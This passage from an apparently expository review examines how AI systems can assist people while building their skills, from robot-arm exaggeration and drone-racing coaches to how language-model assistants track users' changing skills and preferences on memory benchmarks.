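Exaggeration depends on getting the learning rate right. The fitted rule in the user study described an average learner, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn differently. Suppose two people use the half-speed device, one who closes 20% of their error at each try and one who closes 80%. Their average rate is 0.5, so an AI that relied on the average would block the first movement completely for both. The slow learner's θ falls only to 0.8, so they next command 1.25 and the device stops at 0.625 units. The fast learner's θ falls to 0.2, so they command 5 and the device moves 2.5 units, far past the target.

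A wrong choice rule can do similar damage. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a bias that the noisily rational rule leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the transformer will compensate by learning a distorted rule, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways. For example, an AI that mistakes the cautious user's growing boldness for learning will conclude that they started with θ = 1 and will block their first movement. But their θ was already correct at 0.5, and if they learn by the halfway rule, the block will lower it to an incorrect 0.25.

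The linear-quadratic approximation makes this mistake more likely. A quadratic reward treats stopping 2 cm short of a full cup and knocking into it by 2 cm as equally bad, so it can't represent someone who fears only the collision. Tian and colleagues list the approximation as a limitation and mention autonomous cars as a setting that needs something more general. In driving, the penalty for straying from the ideal path doesn't rise smoothly with distance, because it jumps when the car hits a kerb or another car.

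Another criticism comes from *AToM* (2025), a paper on predicting how people move around robots. It objects that a method of this kind assumes the person's model should approach a true value, when there is no true human model. The objection seems weak for the arm's drift, which is a physical quantity whose value the robot has. It is stronger for the cup and the trays, where the "true" value was the robot's own preference.

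Tian and colleagues also point out that neural networks need a lot of data and may fail with people unlike those in the training set. Twelve people aged 18 to 34 supplied the data for the user study.

### Rules for individual people

Taking most of the learning rule from existing theory reduces the amount of data needed. *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a game in which players move a cursor by moving their fingers. A device on the hand records 20 joint angles, and software converts changes in those angles into cursor movements using a formula that the player has to discover through practice. Here θ is the player's implicit estimate of that formula. The learning rule is a set of nonlinear equations based on theories of how people learn movements, so the method does not depend on the linear-quadratic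 approximation.

The software tracks θ with a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the player's state, moves each one forward using the learning rule, and gives more weight to those that best match the observed fingers and cursor. It then simulates practice up to four trials ahead and picks the next target for the cursor. This AI changes what the player practises but not how the device responds.

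Kamboj and colleagues compared three groups of 12 people. One group had random targets, one had whichever target they had recently been worst at reaching, and one had targets chosen with the model. The model group reached 80% learning 109 trials sooner than the random group and 80 trials sooner than the worst-target group. The researchers report the first gain as about 27% in the results and about 23% in the abstract.

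However, "80% learning" refers to the particle filter's own estimate of θ, so the result depends partly on the model being right. The group with model-chosen targets also moved the cursor in significantly straighter paths than both other groups, and that measure doesn't depend on the model. But the groups practised different mixtures of targets, some harder than others, and the random group played before the rest because the model was built from its data.

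The estimate of θ was specific to each player, but the rule was still an average, this time of 12 fitted models. This might slow learning. When the software planned for one simulated participant with a model fitted to another, the participant learned more slowly, and looking further ahead made this worse because the plan relied more heavily on the wrong model. Choosing targets slightly at random reduced the harm. Kamboj and colleagues had added this randomness because, in pilot tests, the software sometimes alternated between the same two targets, which players found tedious and tiring.

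They name a rule that adapts to each person during training as the next step. Salemi, Afkhami Ardekani and colleagues (2025), in *Toward personalized human-in-the-loop training*, work on this with a much simpler rule, the dual-rate model. It splits a person's adaptation into a fast process, which learns and forgets quickly, and a slow one, which does both gradually:

next adaptation = (share retained) · (present adaptation) + (learning rate) · (latest error)

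Each process has its own retention and learning rate, so the rule has only four parameters. Salemi and colleagues estimate these parameters for a person in real time with two methods. One is more than twice as fast and works well when the practice schedule is predictable. The slower one had up to 26% lower errors in unpredictable settings and was less affected by a poor initial guess. Both detected changes in the learning and forgetting rates when the task or the schedule changed. Methods that analyse the whole record afterwards had missed these changes.

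The most detailed individual learning rules come from mice. In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) studied 31 mice learning to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen a pattern appeared on, with sugar water as the reward. Their model gives each mouse a set of weights that determine its choices. After each trial, the weights change by a learning rule plus random noise. The method fits both to that mouse's choices, so it can estimate how much of a change in behaviour the rule explains and how much is noise.

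The fitted rules differed from most reinforcement-learning models, which predict that an animal will learn nothing from an unrewarded choice or become less likely to repeat it. These mice behaved as though an error slightly strengthened the wrong response. The raw data were consistent with this, since the mice earned less than expected on the trial after an error. They also learned one side faster than the other, and the faster side varied between animals. A model that assumed every experience brings a learner closer to the truth, as Noti and colleagues assume for the doctor, would have been wrong about the mice after every error.

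The learning rates also changed over the weeks of training, in different ways for different mice. A learning rule that an AI fitted to a person only at the start of a collaboration might therefore not apply later.

Geadah and Pillow had a median of 22 days of training data and about 12,700 trials per mouse, and each trial had two possible choices and a known reward. A person learning to steer a robot arm may provide only a few dozen attempts, and the AI has to guess the person's goals. Tian and colleagues suggest starting from a model trained on many people and adapting it to each new one. The few dozen attempts would then only need to adjust a learning rule, rather than establish it. Srivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only which situations a person is ready to learn from.

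## Choosing assistance that also builds skill

An AI can help a person succeed at a task without improving their skill. It can also hold back so that they learn, but they fail more often in the meantime. Suppose the newcomer at the robot arm tries to reach the cup three times with the AI and a fourth time alone. During the first three attempts, the AI makes up none, half or all of each shortfall. As before, the newcomer learns by the halfway rule and credits each movement to their own command.

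| Help during practice | Total shortfall over three attempts | Shortfall on the fourth attempt, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Half | 7.9 cm | 3.9 cm |
| All | 0 cm | 6.0 cm |

An AI that gives the same share of help every time can reduce the misses during practice only by increasing the miss afterwards. Noti and colleagues found a similar trade-off when their algorithm had to decide whether to let a doctor use a test the doctor misread. An AI can do better by varying its help according to the situation, the person's skill or the kind of help available. These methods differ mainly in what they assume about how people learn.

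Bragg and Brunskill (2020) give an early example in *Fake It Till You Make It*. They argue that helping people in ways that also promote learning or maintain skill is often worthwhile, and call this "learning-compatible performance support". Their algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, compares the student's action with the best one available. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, the AI may override the student only if the difference in long-run reward exceeds a threshold, and it does so with a probability proportional to that difference. For example, if the AI overrides a 20-point mistake 80% of the time, it overrides a 10-point mistake 40% of the time and might never override a 2-point mistake. Students therefore see the consequences of many of their smaller mistakes.

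Bragg and Brunskill report that students learn much better with high levels of support in several domains, including a complex flight control task. But the AI needs nearly perfect scores for every action, and the method assumes the student learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this assumption suits people learning real tasks.

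### Steering people towards situations they can learn from

In Proximal State Nudging, Srivastava and colleagues assume that people learn most at the edge of their ability. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a student can do alone and what they can do with help. The method turns the gap into a number for each situation s, called its learnability:

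learnability(s) = expected reward from s with help − expected reward from s without help

Suppose that on a straight section of track, a student racing driver earns 90 points alone and 92 with help. The difference is only 2 because the straight is already easy. On a tight bend, they earn 40 alone and 80 with help, a difference of 40. Once the car is sliding towards a wall, they earn 5 alone and 10 with help, so the slide is too hard for them to learn much from.

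The last figure depends on how strong the help is. An AI with most of the control might rescue the sliding car and earn 75 points. The difference would then be 70, and the slide would count as the most learnable of the three situations, although the student is no more ready for it. The formula measures where help makes a difference. If the help is strong enough to succeed at things far beyond the student, that no longer matches where practice is useful.

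To estimate learnability, Srivastava and colleagues train one model to predict reward with help and another to predict it without, subtract the two and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. The AI then uses the estimate in two ways. The first is to choose a route by looking a few steps ahead and scoring each option:

score = w₁ · (average learnability along the route) + w₂ · (task reward)

With both weights at 0.5, a route with a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.65. A route with a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9 scores 0.55, so the AI chooses the first route, which offers less immediate reward but is more instructive for the student.

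The second use is to reduce the AI's share of control where learnability is high:

share of control = (usual share) · (1 − learnability)

If the AI's usual share is 0.8, it falls to 0.24 where learnability is 0.7 and only to 0.64 where learnability is 0.2. Srivastava and colleagues reason that students can connect an outcome to their own action only when the AI does little. Since learnability is the benefit of help, the rule withdraws help most where help would raise the immediate reward most.

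The method worked for simulated students in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier. After 300 attempts, these students landed significantly better without help than students trained with any of three other kinds of assistance, including Stochastic Q-Bumpers. They also did better than students who had practised alone, and they crashed far less during training. The AI updated its learnability estimates every 30 attempts as the students improved. The usual share of control was 0.1, because higher values worsened the students' performance alone without improving it with assistance.

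### Two driving studies

Srivastava and colleagues then tested the method in a driving simulator with 60 people, mostly university students. Thirty drove laps of a racetrack and 30 practised parallel parking. In each study, one group practised with nudging, another practised with a conventional blend in which the AI always had 80% of the control, and a third practised alone. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice.

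On the racetrack, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with nudging as with the conventional blend, a statistically significant difference. Compared with people who had practised alone, the nudging group improved significantly more in smoothness and in how closely they matched an expert's driving, but significantly less in lap time.

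Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving. That may be true, but the instructions asked for speed, so solo practice was best on the measure that participants were trying to improve. However, drivers in both assisted groups had roughly half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone.

In the parking study, people made four practice attempts, then two unassisted attempts from a familiar starting angle and two from an unfamiliar one. Nudging produced larger average gains in speed and in avoiding collisions than either alternative, but the differences were statistically clear mainly for the unfamiliar angle. There, the gain was more than seven times that with the conventional blend, though such a ratio can be large simply because the comparison group hardly improved. During practice, people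 who were nudged had significantly fewer collisions than those who practised alone, though the conventional blend was safer still.

Participants' comments suggest why the unfamiliar angle might have mattered. Those who practised alone mostly mentioned getting used to the steering wheel's sensitivity. The nudged participants more often described parking strategies, such as where to turn the wheel, which would be more useful from a new position.

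In both studies, the AI estimated learnability from other beginners' data and kept those estimates fixed for the session. The racing estimates came from 50 recorded drives and the parking estimates from 272 attempts by 17 people. The AI's help could vary with the car's position and speed, but the AI did not track how the individual driver was changing. Only the assistant for simulated students updated its estimates as they learned.

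The parking version was also simpler than the full method. The AI compared eight starting points for the final manoeuvre and guided the driver to the one with the highest estimated learnability. Estimated learnability was highest directly in front of the parking space, so a rule that always sent people there might have produced much of the benefit. The study did not test such a rule.

### Rewarding a coach for what the learner can do alone

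Proximal State Nudging needs no model of how skill changes, but Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) build one in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Learning to Coach, trains an AI to decide how much to help someone learning to race a drone through a series of gates.

They describe coaching as a game in which the two players have different objectives. The learner wants to fly well now, with whatever help is available. The coach wants the learner to be able to fly well alone. Its reward is the "value of independence", which is the task reward the learner could expect to earn from this moment on if the coach stopped helping for good:

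value of independence(s, θ) = E[r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …], with no further help

Here s is the physical situation, θ is the learner's skill from 0 to 1, r is the task reward at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

As written, this reward depends on the situation as well as on skill, so a coach could raise it by flying the drone to an easy stretch of track without teaching anything. Wang and colleagues prevent this in their theoretical analysis by averaging the value over a fixed set of starting situations.

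The value of independence is also expensive to compute, because the computer would have to work out at every moment how the learner would fly alone from then on. For training, Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with the change in skill since the last step:

coach's reward = θ(t) − θ(t−1)

If skill goes from 0.2 to 0.3, stays there for a step and then rises to 0.5, the rewards are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the total improvement of 0.3. Because θ is hidden in real people, the coach trains in a simulator that generates both the learner's flying and their skill.

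### A simulated learner with assumed learning rates

The simulated learners choose actions by the noisily rational rule, with a β that increases with skill, so beginners fly erratically and experts fly precisely. Unlike the newcomer at the robot arm, these learners have no false beliefs that would make them repeat the same mistake.

Skill changes according to a probabilistic automaton, a set of skill levels with a probability of moving between them after each success or failure. A success can raise the learner's skill, lower it or leave it unchanged, while a failure can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues assume that successes teach beginners most, that failures teach skilled people most, and that skill becomes harder to lose as it grows.

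If one ignores the possibility of losing skill, the chance of moving up a level is

P(success) · (chance of improving after a success) + P(failure) · (chance of improving after a failure)

The numbers below are illustrative. They show what a coach would do if it wanted to make improvement as likely as possible.

| Learner | Chance of improving after a success | Chance of improving after a failure | Success rate alone → with help | Chance of moving up alone → with help |
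|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30% | 5% | 20% → 80% | 10% → 25% |
| Skilled | 10% | 20% | 60% → 95% | 14% → 10.5% |

The coach should help the beginner and leave the skilled learner alone. But suppose the beginner's two learning rates were swapped, so that the beginner learned more from failures than from successes. Their chance of moving up would then be 10% with help and 25% without it, so the coach should not help.

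The advice therefore depends on rates that Wang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They chose the general pattern on educational grounds and randomly varied the exact rates during training so the coach would work with many kinds of learner. After training, it gave a simulated beginner more help than a more skilled learner. This is sensible, but it follows largely from the assumed pattern, so it isn't independent evidence that beginners need more help.

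The automaton also treats a success the same way no matter how much of the flying the AI did. If real beginners learn less from assisted successes than from unassisted ones, as the newcomer did, the simulated coach will overestimate the benefit of helping them.

Wang and colleagues prove a proposition connecting the simpler reward to the value of independence. They assume that people with more skill do at least as well alone, on average, as people with less. If coach A also makes the learner at least as likely to move up as coach B does at every skill level, then learners with coach A have at least as high an expected value of independence over time as learners with coach B.

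The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If both learners start from the same distribution of skill, coach A's learner is at least as likely as coach B's to have reached any given level after the first step and every later one. A higher level never reduces the value of independence.

The proof assumes that skill never falls, although the automaton used for training allows it to fall after a success. Wang and colleagues say that extra conditions could extend the proof to this case. The proposition also doesn't cover two coaches when one is better for beginners and the other for experts. It supports the simpler reward, but it doesn't show that the trained coach has the highest possible value of independence.

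### Coaching drone racers

With real people, the coach has to estimate θ. It keeps a separate estimate for each of the 12 gates and updates each one based on how quickly the person flies that part of the track. After every three coached laps, the person flies one lap unassisted, which gives the coach evidence unaffected by its help. If the person crashes or takes too long, they restart one gate earlier.

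Wang and colleagues tested the coach with 33 people in a drone-racing simulator. Most had never flown a drone. Each person flew two unassisted laps, then about 40 minutes of laps with one of three coaches, then two more unassisted laps. The other two coaches were a fading coach, which reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and a minimal-intervention coach, which changed the person's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same kinds of spoken advice and visual cues.

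| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fading on a schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal intervention | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The p-values in the table compare each group before and after coaching. They show that people improved with Learning to Coach, but not that it was better than the alternatives. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, with only 11 people in each, the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, so differences of this size could plausibly have arisen by chance. The averages are promising, and a larger study could settle whether the advantage is real.

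No group practised alone, so forty minutes of unaided flying might have improved lap times just as much. In the racing-car study, solo practice improved lap times more than nudging did. The coached people may have had fewer crashes during practice, but we can't tell without a solo group for comparison.

Even in the "unassisted" laps, software controlled the drone's thrust and pitch, so participants only steered. Wang and colleagues judged that beginners could not learn all four controls in 40 minutes. Their results therefore concern how well people learn to steer, and controlling the whole drone might require a different balance between help and practice.

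### Learning which help to give from recorded decisions

Help can also take the form of information, such as a recommendation or an explanation. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used offline reinforcement learning to study how an AI should choose between these kinds of help. Offline reinforcement learning finds a policy from existing records instead of trying new actions on people. The method needs no explicit rule for how people learn, but it assumes that the records contain enough evidence of which help leads to learning.

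Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, a set that included pilates was better than one that included running. The AI had four options: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation that the participant had to ask for.

To create the records, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each and assigned them kinds of help at random. The system described each question by five things, which gave 64 possible situations:

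- whether the person scored high or low on "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is to do demanding thinking;
- which of four concepts, such as safety, decided the answer;
- whether the AI's recommendation was right;
- how well the person had done on that concept so far;
- how much they had known at the start.

The reward for each piece of help combined two outcomes:

reward = (1 − λ) · (correct answer now) + λ · (correct answer later, without help)

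λ was 0 for the accuracy policy and 1 for the learning policy. Under the learning policy, each piece of help received credit for the person's later unaided answer on the same concept. If someone saw four explanations about safety and then got the next safety test right, all four got the credit.

This is a weak signal because each unaided answer was a choice between two options, so a person who had learned nothing would still be right half the time by guessing. The 142 participants gave 852 such answers after receiving help, and the algorithm had to use these to choose among four kinds of help in 64 situations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that many education studies derive teaching policies from fewer than 3,000 recorded student histories, and that the resulting policies can be ineffective.

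The accuracy policy mostly showed recommendations and explanations when the AI was right and often withheld help when the AI was wrong. It also let people with a low need for cognition request a recommendation when the AI was wrong. These people asked for one only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so this option was nearly the same as giving no help. The learning policy gave people with a low need for cognition mostly explanations without recommendations, which left them to work out the answer.

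Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, the accuracy policy led to significantly more correct decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% right with this policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. But the policy had access to whether the AI was wrong, which the researchers acknowledge was unrealistic. A real system would have only an uncertain estimate. This access probably explains much of the gain, since the policy could withhold wrong advice that people might otherwise have followed.

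The learning policy was less successful and never produced significantly better unaided answers than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, it beat the accuracy policy, but only among people with a low need for cognition. That advantage disappeared in the second experiment, where the six policies did not differ significantly in the overall comparison.

The researchers suggest that people got too little practice in the second experiment, which had 15 practice questions instead of 21 to make room for more tests. They also think that the available kinds of help didn't teach well. For example, people might read in an explanation that pilates improves flexibility, but not learn how to weigh flexibility against a person's other needs. If none of the options teaches well, even a perfect policy for choosing between them can't help people learn much.

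A follow-up study therefore changed the explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict which exercises a typical person would choose and explain why its own choice was better. Among 628 participants in five groups, these explanations improved people's unaided decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI's help were as accurate as they were with ordinary explanations.

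The AI modelled only an average user, making the same prediction for everyone, and included no learning rule. Predicted choices improved learning more than randomly selected ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may have come from comparing two options at all rather than from anticipating what people would think. The researchers suggest that individual predictions might work better.

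### Testing whether people have learned

All of these methods aim to improve what people can do alone, and the studies test people without help. The studies differ in what else they tested.

| Study | After a delay | On new cases | Compared with practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, racing | No | No, same track | Yes |
| Srivastava and colleagues, parking | No | Yes, new starting angle | Yes |
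| Wang and colleagues, drone racing | No | No, same track | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues, two experiments on choosing exercises | No | Yes, other fictional people | No |

None of these studies tested people days or weeks later, and the follow-up on contrastive explanations also covered only short-term effects. A delayed test could reverse the ranking of two coaches from an immediate test. Suppose that straight after practice, people trained by coach A handle a difficult turn 80% of the time and people trained by coach B handle it 60% of the time. If the success rate halves every three days for coach A's group and every 14 days for coach B's, then a week later coach A's group succeeds 16% of the time and coach B's 42%.

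Testing people on new cases shows whether they have learned something general or only memorized the practice task. A driver can learn when to brake for one bend without getting better at judging bends in general. The parking study shows how much such tests can matter, since its clearest benefit appeared only from an angle that people had not practised. But a new angle is a small change, and someone who can park in the same space from a different position may still struggle on a busy street.

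Asking people whether they have learned is not a good substitute. In the first experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a low need for cognition who thought they had learned more really had learned more, on average. The researchers found no such relationship among people with a high need for cognition, or in either group in the second experiment.

Who chooses when to use the help also matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help in one of them. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, but they may have asked because they were already struggling. Later skill in the study was more closely related to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked for help, so an AI that only counts requests would miss the more closely related factor.

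Some of this testing can be part of ordinary work. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace-learning system in which people do a project with an AI coach and then attempt a related task on their own, with limits on the help they can request. The system does not estimate their skill or decide when to phase out help, but it records what they did with the coach and what they did without it. A second independent task a few weeks later would add the delayed test.

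## How language-model assistants track a user who is changing

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has only text about a particular user, which it interprets using what it learned in training. It usually has no numerical estimate of the user's skill and no formula for how that skill changes. Whether it can track someone who is learning depends on what the text contains and how well the model interprets it.

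### Where an assistant holds information about a user

The assistant's most detailed source of information about a user is the current conversation, which the model processes in full, up to a length limit, before each reply. If a user misuses a command early on and uses it correctly an hour later, the conversation contains both attempts in order. But nothing marks the later attempt as replacing the earlier one, so the model has to infer that. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that language models keep nothing from one interaction to the next by default.

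Stored memories fill that gap. According to *PersistBench* (2026), software extracts short statements about the user, after each turn in ChatGPT and at the end of each session in Claude. In the simplest designs, it then pastes the whole list into the instructions that accompany the next question. Such a list can represent change only if its statements are dated, revised or deleted. Otherwise, "new to Python" stays on the list even after the user has learned Python. *CogEvo-Edu* (2025) reports that tutoring systems typically approximate a student's state with similar materials, namely long conversation histories or rough summaries, sometimes with a simple profile added.

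Training also gives the model habits, such as how much code it writes before explaining anything. These habits are in its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its replies, and ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The weights may also contain general knowledge of how people learn, but they are the same for every user, so they can't record that a particular user has improved.

### One programmer, three sessions

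Suppose a programmer asks an assistant about the same data-analysis library three times. On 3 March they want to combine two tables, and the assistant writes the code. On 17 March they write the code themselves and get it working after a hint that they are matching the wrong columns. On 5 May they combine two tables alone and ask how to make the program faster.

An assistant that stored "beginner" in March will probably answer the May question by explaining what combining tables means. An assistant that credits the user with every working program will instead overestimate the user's skill. The last two columns of the table show estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing, with the same illustrative values as before. The estimate that records help counts a session in which the assistant wrote the code neither as practice nor as evidence of mastery.

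| Session | Who wrote the code | Stored note | Estimated mastery, help recorded | Estimated mastery, help ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The assistant | Beginner | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 17 March | The user, with a hint | Beginner | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 5 May | The user | Beginner | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The two estimates are fairly close by May, but in March they would have led the assistant to give very different help. Neither accounts for forgetting during the seven weeks between the last two sessions.

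A better record could be a dated note, with no formula: "Combining tables: assistant wrote it, 3 March; needed a hint, 17 March; managed alone, 5 May." Keeping the evidence makes the conclusion easier to revise. For example, the May code might have come from a colleague or another AI, and if the programmer later can't explain it, the assistant can discount that entry.

The note also covers one skill instead of the whole library, since someone who combines tables easily may never have drawn a chart. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that too coarse a list of skills can produce estimates that are internally consistent but educationally wrong.

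*IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor in which six software agents share one versioned record of the learner's mastery and misconceptions. Each agent has its own job, such as giving hints or scheduling reviews. The versions let someone check how each estimate changed. David and Ghosh validated the system only with simulated learners.

Keeping versions is useful only if the system detects when an entry is wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes a tutor called TASA that lowers its estimates of a student's mastery over time to allow for forgetting. But the survey found no education benchmark that tests whether a system can detect a mistaken mastery update and undo it.

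### Tests on outdated information

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether assistants notice changes in a user's circumstances. The researchers used language models to help write 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers hid each pair of remarks in a long chat history and asked three kinds of question. In the cycling scenario, the first asked whether the user still cycled to work, the second wrongly assumed they did by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day, and the third simply requested a commuting plan for the week.

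The table averages the results for simple changes, such as a new address, and for changes with indirect consequences, such as the broken leg.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
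| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, mostly answered as if the fact were still true when a request assumed it was. This matters for learners, because people often ask for help as if they still couldn't do things they have since learned.

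LightMem is an existing memory system that stores and retrieves notes. When new evidence arrived, the outdated note was among the three it retrieved in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those notes for updating. CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, decides what to do with old notes as soon as new information arrives. It also checks related topics, so an injury can lead it to mark a cycling habit as outdated. CUPMem greatly improved resistance to false assumptions but helped less with ordinary requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system did better on those, though a stronger base model might improve CUPMem too.

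Some of the scenarios require inferences that go beyond the evidence. In one, a user accustomed to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved, though they could be on holiday. Human experts reviewed every scenario, but it would still be sensible for an assistant to ask the user before rewriting its notes.

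### When preferences change but nobody says so

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models track changed preferences, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversations each. In the paper's example, a user likes to discuss philosophy through questions and answers. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. The model must choose which of five replies she would now like best. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually matches the old preference.

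Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. These totals are weak evidence of whether models detect changes in the user. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, had all answered wrongly without the conversation history, which lowered scores. A looser filter raised average accuracy by 11.9 percentage points.

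All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. When models answered wrongly, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. The failure to update is therefore consistent but fairly small, and the models also had trouble with preferences that had never changed.

A follow-up with newer models tested whether the long history was the problem. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and 27.0% with only the relevant conversations, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use the new preference once the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from the life event.

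Search tools did not help assistants track changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when a standard keyword search selected what it read. The search found the relevant conversation slightly less often than random selection would have, because a conversation about a promotion, for example, shares few words with a question about philosophy.

When three human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. Their task was easier, though, because they had the relevant facts side by side.

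Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to find out how often events change preferences. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the events changed preferences substantially, which they defined as two to five of the six ratings moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that revised its profile of a user after every promotion or house move would therefore usually be wrong. Asking the user would often work better, but an assistant can't get credit for asking on a multiple-choice test.

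### Remembering what someone used to believe

A learning-aware model also needs information about what a person believed earlier to estimate how quickly they are learning. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested whether language models can track these earlier beliefs in conversations between simulated people. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others think, want or know. In one conversation, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models had to identify what the customer believed before and after, and when the belief changed.

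Six models averaged 63.9% accuracy in identifying the current belief and 67.5% in identifying when it changed, but only 27.7% in identifying the earlier belief, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1% on the earlier belief, so it must have chosen some wrong answer more often than guessing would, perhaps the updated belief. The models were fairly small or old, so newer systems may do better. The test was also artificial, since language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, which came from fixed templates.

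This seems to contradict the tests in which models kept using outdated information. The difference may be that the simulated customer signals the change with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", while the cyclist never mentions giving up the bike. Models seem to rely heavily on the latest explicit statement, even when it is out of date. The effect of one added sentence in HorizonBench fits this explanation, although no study here tested it directly.

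In *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in ten models across 78,100 questions about people whose mental states change over several connected scenes. The models scored 44.7% below humans on average, and they did significantly worse when they had to reason about how those states changed.

### Predicting a collaborator's next thought

These benchmarks rely on invented people. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead records what real collaborators were thinking. The collaborators did the Map Task, in which a guide has a map showing a route and a follower has the same map without the route. They exchange text messages while the follower tries to draw the route. The dataset covers 25 pairs and 2,987 actions.

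Participants briefly described their thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards, they labelled each of their actions with how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner seemed to understand, and why they had acted. For example, a follower might say they erased a line to repair a misunderstanding. Participants' labels generally agreed more as the task went on, so the data captured a changing state.

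Six language models then predicted each person's next action and next set of labels. The label predictions drew on the person's earlier labels, which a real assistant would not have.

| What the models predicted | Accuracy for guides | Accuracy for followers |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the team's goal was | 35–56% | 55–88% |
| The person's own reason for acting | 23–33% | 52–70% |

The person's own reason was the hardest label to predict. "Executing the agreed plan" accounted for about 41% of these labels in an average test session, counting both roles, so the models' predictions for guides may have been no better than always giving that answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had trained on other pairs, predicted followers' labels best. This suggests that larger models lack relevant training as much as ability.

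Giving GPT-5.5 the person's real labels for what they were thinking only slightly improved its predictions of the type of action a follower would take next. Accuracy rose from 56% to 58% when the guide could see the drawing, and from 59% to 61% when the guide couldn't. The task involved two people and lasted about half an hour, so the results may not carry over to someone who works with an AI for months.

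### Simulated students

Real students are expensive to study, so researchers often use language models to simulate them. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes simulated students as a way to train and evaluate AI tutors and human teachers. The simplest method is a prompt that describes a student and a mistake they tend to make. Some researchers instead train a model on real students' answers, but such data are scarce.

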